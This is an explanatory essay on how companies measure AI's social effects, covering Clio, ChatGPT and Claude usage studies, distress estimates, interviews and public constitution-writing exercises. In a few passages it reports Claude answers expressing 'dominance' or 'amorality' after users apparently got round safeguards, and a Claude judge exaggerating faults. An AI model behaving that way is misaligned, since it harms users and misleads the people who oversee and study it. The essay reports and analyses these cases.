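1. Clio extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls "facets". Ordinary software can count the messages, while a Claude model identifies the language or summarises the task, with instructions to leave out private details. Here it recorded that the user wanted a social media caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
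2. Clio groups similar summaries. A model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups, placing each summary in the group whose average is closest to it.
3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description. The caption request ended up in a group about writing social media captions.
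4. There can be thousands of groups, so Claude arranges them under broader headings. The captions group comes under social media content, which comes under digital marketing.
5. Clio applies privacy thresholds. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a Claude model removes any description that still contains private information.

Using Clio to analyze 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49 in 2024. The main advantage of usage data over a benchmark is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. For example, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and Anthropic banned them.

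That discovery came from a safety investigation, where the privacy rules are looser. In these investigations, Anthropic switches off the size limits and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. The claim that nobody reads the conversations therefore applies to research but not to enforcement.

Clio has also helped Anthropic adjust its safeguards. In October 2024 the company released a model that could operate a computer, and its safety team used Clio to see how people used the model and refine the protections. Clio also helped reveal mistakes in the automatic filters, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a broader aim of turning research findings into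 changes to Claude's behaviour and new evaluations, but the best-documented changes concern safeguards.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy fell to 84 per cent, partly because Claude tended to be evasive about those subjects. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations where the summary left out one of several topics.

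To test privacy protection, the company tracked 5,000 real conversations through the process. About 10 per cent of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. A Claude model did the grading, but it had scored 98 per cent on a separate test of 1,237 examples.

These are good results for identifying topics, but researchers interested in social effects often want to know other things, such as whether the user was upset or whether Claude behaved badly. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't cover such judgements.

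It describes two common errors. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, however trivial, unless it can answer "nothing notable". Claude also tends to assume the worst when describing a group of conversations, partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer "overconfidence". Anyone counting these labels would greatly overestimate how often things go wrong.

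Group sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, even though about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

### Why conversations are not people

Readers can misinterpret even a perfectly accurate classifier's results if they mistake the number of conversations for the number of people. The following example uses invented numbers for a chatbot with 100 users.

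| Invented example | People | Conversations each | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, who ask only about code | 10 | 42 | 420 |
| Everyone else, who never asks about code | 90 | 2 | 180 |

Coding makes up 70 per cent of the conversations, but only 10 per cent of the people ask about it. If 100 more people sign up and each has two conversations about recipes, coding drops to 52.5 per cent of conversations, even though the programmers haven't changed their habits. Someone who saw only the drop from 70 to 52.5 per cent might conclude that programmers were losing interest.

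Usage data don't always show how use is distributed among people. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. That is an average of 1.7 sessions each, but the average doesn't show how unevenly people used the tool. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that outsiders don't know how much of the text ChatGPT processes comes from a small group of heavy users.

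### What people do with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, covers consumer accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until July 2025, when about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted it. The study used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while DeepLearning.AI's summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, describes 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. The summaries differ on the sample's size and unit, and readers need to know the unit to interpret the study's percentages.

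Practical guidance accounted for 28.3 per cent of ChatGPT use, writing for 28.1 per cent and looking for information for 21.3 per cent. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. People were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share is roughly 50 million messages a day. The percentage doesn't show whether these messages came from many people who occasionally wanted advice or from a few who talked to ChatGPT for hours.

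The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* suggests that different kinds of people may have joined. Chatterji and colleagues checked this by following groups of users who had signed up at different times, and found that the change came mainly from existing users shifting towards personal use. Work messages still more than tripled over the year, from about 213 million to about 716 million a day, so their falling share did not mean that people were giving up on AI at work.

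OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that, in data from 100,000 conversations, the share of consumer account use that was for work kept falling until December 2025. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reported that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country. But OpenAI excludes business accounts and its programming tool, Codex, and acknowledges that the figures probably understate business and technical use. If an employer buys accounts for its staff, some of their work use will disappear from the published data even though they are using ChatGPT more.

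### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, and classifies how the person and the model worked together.

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types of interaction. Two count as "automation", in which the user either hands over a task with little further input ("directive") or mainly responds to Claude's output with corrections (a "feedback loop"). The other three count as "augmentation", in which the user develops a piece of work together with Claude, asks Claude to check work, or tries to learn something.

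The two categories are fairly hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, but another reader might well call that working together. The labels also describe a conversation rather than a job, so they don't show what the user would have done without Claude. Someone who asks for a translation of a document might otherwise have paid a translator, struggled through it with a dictionary, or not bothered.

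In the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 1 million conversations from one week in February, drawn from Claude.ai and from its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts augmentation at 53 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, up from 52 per cent the previous November. Automation is much more common in the API, where Anthropic put it at 77 per cent of business use in September 2025.

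Changes in the products can look like changes in how people work. Programming was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which uses the API and splits each job into many small requests that the classifier labels as separate tasks. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 per cent in the API. A researcher with only the Claude.ai data would have seen programming decline while it was growing overall.

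The latest edition, from June 2026, also includes evidence that the product people use affects how much they delegate. The median Claude.ai conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with one human prompt in the median Claude Code session that did so. More capable models explain some of the difference, but Anthropic (2026) found that people still delegated more in Claude Code in sessions running on the same class of model, an effect that a capability evaluation would have missed.

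For the June edition, Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 people. Those whose use of Claude was most automated were the most optimistic about AI's effects on their pay and job security. Delegating tasks may have gone well for them, or optimists may be more willing to delegate. The result held when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Only 12 per cent of the linked sample were women, and about 30 per cent were computing and mathematical workers, who make up 4 per cent of American employment.

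### Expressed values and signs of distress

Usage data can also help a developer check whether its model behaves as intended. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic filtered 700,000 Claude conversations from one week of February 2025 to the 308,210 that involved some judgement. Claude models then identified the values that seemed to guide each answer, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about a relationship. The researchers found 3,307 different values, most of them related to being professional, clear and helpful.

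Claude strongly supported the values a user expressed in 28.2 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. A few small groups of answers expressed "dominance" or "amorality", probably because users had found ways round Claude's safeguards, so the same method might help the company detect such attempts. But the judge was also a Claude model, which may be inclined to recognise the values its developer trained it to have. A model can also express honesty in its answers without being honest, so the study is better evidence of how Claude behaves than of what motivates it.

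OpenAI's estimates of distress concern the users. In October 2025 the company published the following figures for a typical week.

| Sign in ChatGPT conversations | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

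ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI published shares of both users and messages, which is good practice, because the share of messages alone would have made the problem look several times smaller.

When events are this rare, small classifier errors can greatly distort the estimate. If the classifier flagged 7 users in 10,000 as possibly psychotic or manic and 5 of those were false alarms, it would be wrong about only 0.05 per cent of users, but most of the people it flagged would be counted wrongly. It will also miss people who never mention their distress to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures significantly.

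The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already distressed. OpenAI's joint study with MIT had the same limitation in its findings on loneliness.

However, a company can respond to a problem it didn't cause. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and said the new version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers. It also added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. These changes are much clearer than those most usage studies have led to. But the estimates may not have been the main reason, because the parents of a teenager who had killed himself were already suing the company.

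### From usage to social effects

Usage data records what people ask for, but rarely what happens next. In the Economic Index, Claude judges whether a conversation succeeded. The March edition found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks. They may have learned to use Claude well, or people who got poor results may have left before six months, and Anthropic has no way to include those who left.

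A conversation can also seem successful but lead to a poor outcome. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots often named a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer. A classifier might have labeled those transcripts as successes. The trial detected the failure because it tested participants after the conversation ended.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002 per cent broke Anthropic's election rules. The company can use such figures to decide which safeguards need attention. But 0.002 per cent of 250,000 is only five conversations, too few to tell whether abuse is growing. The percentages also don't measure whether an answer changed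 anyone's vote.

A second limitation is that each dataset covers one company's customers, not the whole economy. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while programming made up only about 4 per cent of messages in the ChatGPT study. The two studies define and count their categories differently, but these differences are too small to explain such a large gap. Estimates of AI's effects on programmers could therefore vary widely depending on whether they use Claude or ChatGPT data.

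*Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares ten measures of how "exposed" each occupation is to AI, all derived from the records of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It warns that a change in one of these measures may reflect who has started using a platform rather than what AI can do. It also cites a survey of workers' self-reported AI use, in which the most common 5 per cent of tasks accounted for 19 per cent of use, compared with 57 per cent in chat records. One reason for the difference is that a classifier has to infer which job a conversation belongs to, and a request to tidy up a spreadsheet could come from an accountant, a nurse or a football coach.

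Data that covers many developers solves part of this problem. *State of AI* (2026) draws on data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to more than 300 models from over 60 companies. It mostly uses metadata, such as which model someone chose and how much text it processed, so it can compare developers but shows less about what people used the models for. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from typical users, because they choose to go through an intermediary that most ChatGPT users have never heard of.

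All these datasets leave out people who don't use AI, and adding more conversations to the sample would not include them. These people include translators who have lost clients, teachers who mark AI-written essays, and job applicants who are rejected by an automated filter.

### Comparing usage with employment figures

Unlike usage data, employment figures include people who never use AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports an analysis of American office work by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9 per cent by February 2026, while other private employment grew 4.1 per cent. Output in the office sectors kept growing, so output per worker rose.

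That was a sharp change from 2010 to 2019, when the same sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year. These sectors account for more than 40 per cent of American output and about 20 per cent of employment. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, argues that they have become the main source of rising productivity across the economy.

People use Claude for a great deal of computing and office work, and employment figures show weakness in the same broad area. There are also signs that people starting their careers may be most at risk. In the Economic Index survey, over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions were making up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring.

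But usage data can't show how much of the decline in office jobs is due to AI. The decline began around the time ChatGPT launched, before employers could have reorganised much work around it. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists automation, including AI, as one cause, along with companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and streamlining their operations since. If white-collar hiring would have slowed anyway, the comparison with the 2010s also overstates how much of the decline could be due to AI.

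Classifying AI use as automation or augmentation is of limited help in judging its effect on employment. If a programmer gets twice as much done by working closely with Claude, her use counts as augmentation, but her employer may then decide not to hire a second programmer.

The Economic Index survey has a related gap. Only 10 per cent of respondents thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, slightly below the normal American rate of job loss. That is reassuring about layoffs, but most respondents had jobs, so the survey would be a poor way to detect harm if it came mainly from employers opening fewer positions.

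To connect usage with employment, researchers need data on both from the same workplace. Wilmers and colleagues had such data for Anthropic. They followed employees over time and found that output, including code per person and sales per representative, rose as people adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people's attention had become the bottleneck.

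This is better evidence than a count of conversations because it includes what the work produced and whom the company hired. But the employees chose when to adopt the tools, and more code is not necessarily more useful code. Anthropic also sells the product and has unusually enthusiastic staff. We would learn much more about the economy from a study of a hundred ordinary employers that adopted AI at different times.

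### Giving outsiders access

Most of the usage figures come from the companies whose products they describe. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers real AI conversations for analysis. Outsiders can check public collections like this in full, but the people who contribute to them may not be typical. WildChat, for example, contains far more casual and creative use than Claude's usage records.

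Companies can also publish their results as data. OpenAI lets researchers download the Signals figures. But OpenAI has already chosen the categories and run the classifiers, so a researcher who suspects that a category is wrong can't reclassify the messages.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups investigated their own questions about Claude's use. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but couldn't stop them from publishing unwelcome findings.

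The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed, though it isn't clear which came first. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and these estimates correlated with the times developers had taken in an earlier study.

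The outside groups still had to trust Anthropic, which chose partners it already knew, drew the samples and ran the analysis. It altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the open-ended groups, and told the researchers why each time. It also withdrew one set of Oxford results because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading descriptions. The withdrawal may well have been right, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it against the conversations.

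Letting researchers see more usage data would help, but it makes privacy harder to protect. Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. In two weeks they identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, are less reassured. They attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations and recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the system to more researchers gives more people a motive and an opportunity. They didn't attack the live system, so the 65 per cent is not an estimate of the risk to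 actual users. The result does show that several imperfect protections can still fail when combined, and that the reliability of an audit depends on its assumptions about the attacker.

Annamalai and colleagues want formal privacy guarantees instead. The best-known kind, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions. Stronger protection would also probably mean less detail about small groups of users, including people in distress.

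Governments could also require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to share data with approved researchers who study certain risks to society. But Anthropic found even three studies slow and expensive to support, so a law that just ordered companies to give everyone access might not achieve much. A cheaper first step would be to let an independent auditor read a small random sample of conversations under strict confidentiality and report how often the company's labels were wrong.

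## Surveys, interviews and public deliberation

Usage data can show that someone asked Claude to draft a report, but a company has to ask that person whether they used the draft, felt good about it or now fear for their job.

Researchers can ask people what AI has done for them, what they expect it to do, or how they think a model should behave. People can be sincere but wrong about their own experience, as the developers in METR's study were about their speed. Nobody can check an expectation until the predicted date arrives. Opinions about how a model should behave are preferences rather than measurements, and they affect the model only if the company acts on them.

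### Interviews run by Claude

Interviewing a thousand people normally takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic built a version of Claude, called Anthropic Interviewer, that interviews people by text for 10 to 15 minutes each. Researchers set the goal and edit the interview plan, the model asks follow-up questions, and Claude then helps sort the transcripts by theme.

Anthropic's *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) describes a first test on 1,250 professionals. The company found them through crowdworker platforms, where people do small tasks online, and required them to have a main job other than crowdwork. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science.

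In the general group, 86 per cent said that AI saved them time, 69 per cent mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and 55 per cent were anxious about its effect on their future. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI. Chat records would rarely show that kind of silence, and a manager who asked staff directly might not hear about it either.

All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas. Among the scientists, 91 per cent wanted more help from AI, though in 79 per cent of their interviews the main obstacle was not trusting it enough.

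When asked about AI's main role in their work, 65 per cent of participants described augmentation, or working together with the model. In Anthropic's usage data, reported in the Economic Index at the time, only 47 per cent of tasks fell into that category. Anthropic lists three possible explanations but can't tell which of them account for the gap. The two sets of data came from different people, and some people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which the records wouldn't show. Participants may also like to think of themselves as more involved than they are.

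For the second, much larger study, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to take an interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 81 per cent of participants said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. Participants' most common worries were unreliable answers (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 per cent).

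The same person often had both a hope about AI and the matching fear. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to worry about depending on it. A user in South Korea described confiding in Claude during a strained friendship and losing the friend.

Views on education were similarly mixed. A third of participants mentioned benefits for learning, and 17 per cent worried about people losing the ability to think for themselves. Teachers and academics were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to have seen this loss. Among tradespeople, 45 per cent had experienced learning benefits and only 4 per cent had seen such a loss. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn. This does not fit easily with the tutoring trials, where the biggest gain came from lessons that gave students little choice about using AI. But the trials tested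 what students had learned, whereas the tradespeople gave their own judgements.

### Who the interviews leave out

Everyone in the larger study had found Claude useful enough to keep using it. Claude rated the transcripts and classed 67 per cent of participants as viewing AI positively, with no country below 60 per cent. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index of 42 out of 100, based on more than 7,300 American adults, which means that sentiment was more negative than positive. The two measures differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if people who dislike AI don't open accounts. As with usage data, a bigger sample wouldn't correct this selection bias.

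The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The interviewer first asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and later asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision. Anthropic acknowledges that this order could have encouraged people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and fears.

The interviewer may also have influenced the answers, because participants were discussing AI with Anthropic's own model, Claude. Another copy of Claude then classified what they said. Some people may be more polite with such an interviewer and others more candid, so it is hard to guess which way the answers would shift. Anthropic could measure the effect by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer or to another company's model.

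Open questions also produce much lower figures than lists do. In the interviews, a worry counted only if the person raised it, and 22 per cent raised jobs or the economy. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for its Anthropic Public Record series, 64 per cent feared that AI would cause job losses, and 56 per cent feared becoming dependent on it for thinking. The interviews covered only Claude users, from around the world, which explains some of the gap on jobs. But even among North American interviewees, only about a quarter raised jobs or the economy. A company or a campaigner could therefore quote whichever figure suited their case.

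*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll by Elon University. Among chatbot users, 51 per cent felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39 per cent felt they were becoming too dependent, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated. Most still described their experience as generally positive, so the combination of satisfaction and unease doesn't seem to be an artefact of Anthropic's method.

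These studies are useful for deciding what to measure next. After the larger one, Anthropic planned a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time and said the worries about jobs would help it design research, but it named no particular change to Claude.

### What staff expect and what the public expects

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic employees. Both groups answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

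| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

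The second and third rows cover only American adults with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work. The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, not by asking people to predict growth, so the figures also depend on that model's assumptions.

Park (2026) describes the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know". The researchers excluded these answers, so the public figures describe only people who were willing to guess. A repeat survey in September gave almost the same growth figure, but the share expecting a Nobel-level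 discovery rose to 44 per cent.

The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups have similar ideas about how jobs respond to AI but different experiences of the technology. That seems plausible, because few other workplaces are yet like Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that staff spend part of their time on "meta-work", such as building tools to track what their AI agents are doing.

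This matters because employees decide which social effects to study and how urgent they are. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 will probably want to prepare for mass unemployment. They may spend less time on unreliable answers, the most common worry in the interviews, if they assume the next model will fix the problem. A team with the public's expectations might instead prepare too slowly.

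The survey doesn't show which group is right. Staff see new models early and know what is in development, but they work at an unusual company and may have joined it because they already expected AI to advance quickly. Some questions covered 2027 as well as 2030, so researchers will soon be able to check some of the answers against what happened. Until then, a company could at least ask outsiders to review its list of priorities.

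The divide goes beyond one company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of AI experts and 23 per cent of the American public are positive about AI's effect on jobs. But people who disagree about how well AI will turn out can evidently still want many of the same protections. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed both groups and found that both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that government oversight would be too lax.

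### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

A company that asks people about their hopes still makes every decision itself. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public write the rules for a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believed was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

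The experiment built on an existing method, Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of its answers are better. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Because the principles are written in ordinary language, people with no technical background can propose them.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race because their survey company didn't track it for them. They also turned away people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after pilot runs without this filter produced poor data. At the time only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

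Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on a constitution couldn't meet. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

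Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree with it by the same chance for the other group:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 95 per cent of a large group and 60 per cent of a small one support a statement, it scores 0.57, although most participants like it. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach only if slightly more than 85 per cent of each group agreed, or if stronger support in one group made up for weaker support in the other. Their only reason for choosing that number was that it gave them 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which made it more likely that the training process would work without modification.

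They then merged similar statements and turned the results into principles for training. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard constitution.

The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test. A typical question describes two people without evidence about which of them did something, to test whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model was more likely to reframe the matter positively than refuse to answer.

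The experiment shows that a developer can use public input without making its model less capable. It is weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, because it compared just one public constitution with one company constitution. Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles themselves and presumably got the same model. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

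A legal paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), objects that the process was a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since a statement needed far more than a bare majority. But the scoring protected a minority only if the software identified it as a group, and the software identified just two groups. Wheelchair users, for instance, could have unanimously opposed a statement without noticeably changing either group's average. The high threshold also tended to exclude divisive statements, which are the ones a company has the least authority to decide on alone.

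Anthropic later used a small part of this research's results when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, adding a principle about respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI asked around 1,000 people to review model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt to compare the Model Spec with public opinion and change it where the two differed.

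About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose between 5 and 20 prompts for each person, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and gave four possible answers to each prompt. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred. OpenAI didn't show them the whole Model Spec.

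A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, regardless of what was in the Model Spec.

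OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model then checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher could pick up subtler points: in one conversation, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

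OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, put off others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the updates covered the company's guidelines on political content. Some changes clarified what the document already meant, while others altered a principle. The company was less willing to change its highest-level rules, and it didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they had wanted.

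### Consultation without power

Critics call exercises like these "democracy washing" when a company consults the public to look accountable but keeps all the power. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, made a similar complaint in 1969. She ranked kinds of participation as rungs on a ladder, and classed consultation as tokenism when people could speak but had no power to make officials heed them.

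| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with professionals | Anthropic, using Claude | 1,250 crowdworkers with other jobs | Published transcripts, more interviews |
| Interviews with users | Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | A further study of wellbeing |
| Expectations survey | Anthropic | An online panel and company staff | A published comparison |
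| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers set the topic, participants added statements | 1,002 Americans who knew of generative AI | A research model, one principle in Claude 3 |
| Collective alignment | OpenAI chose the prompts | About 1,000 people who read English | Some changes to the Model Spec |

None of these exercises required a company to change a product. Anthropic's participants had the most say over the agenda because they could write their own principles. The researchers trained a model on the principles that passed, but only as an experiment. OpenAI's participants could only react to prompts the company had picked, but OpenAI added some of their preferences to the document that guides its products.

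The charge hardly applies to an ordinary survey, which is only meant to find something out. It applies more when a company presents research as participation. Anthropic calls its interviewer "our latest step to center human voices" in AI development, and traces this work back to Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023, participants voted on text that went into training, whereas in 2025 they answered questions and the company decided what to do with the answers. This is a step down Arnstein's ladder of participation, even with 80 times as many people. Likewise, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control", but the thousand people involved have little control because their suggestions have to pass internal review.

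One reply is that people may accept rules they dislike if the process for choosing them was fair. Huang and colleagues take this argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, and point out that every participant in their process had an equal chance to speak and vote. But the argument is much weaker if the company can discard the result, because the fair process no longer decides the rules.

A better reply for OpenAI is that its participants judged each answer separately, without considering what would happen if millions of people got the same kind of answer. Someone might reasonably want a model to write a persuasive political message for them, but society might be worse off if the same rule allowed mass manipulation. A company that simply adopted these preferences would ignore the systemic effects that a sociotechnical approach is supposed to include.

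That is a good reason not to be bound by a quick ranking exercise, but it doesn't justify ignoring a citizens' assembly whose members have spent weeks hearing evidence and arguing with each other. Neither company's exercise included that kind of deliberation. On Polis, people vote on one another's statements but don't discuss them, and OpenAI's participants worked alone. OpenAI lists the lack of time for deliberation among the weaknesses of its study.

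Both companies also published their data, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did. This is valuable, and a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to do it. OpenAI went further and announced that it had rejected some proposals.

A company that isn't ready to give up its veto could limit it by promising in advance to adopt any principle that passes an agreed threshold, unless it publishes a specific legal, technical or safety reason for refusing. This would give the public some real power over the result, and anyone could check whether the company had kept its promise.

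## What published papers and model reports cover

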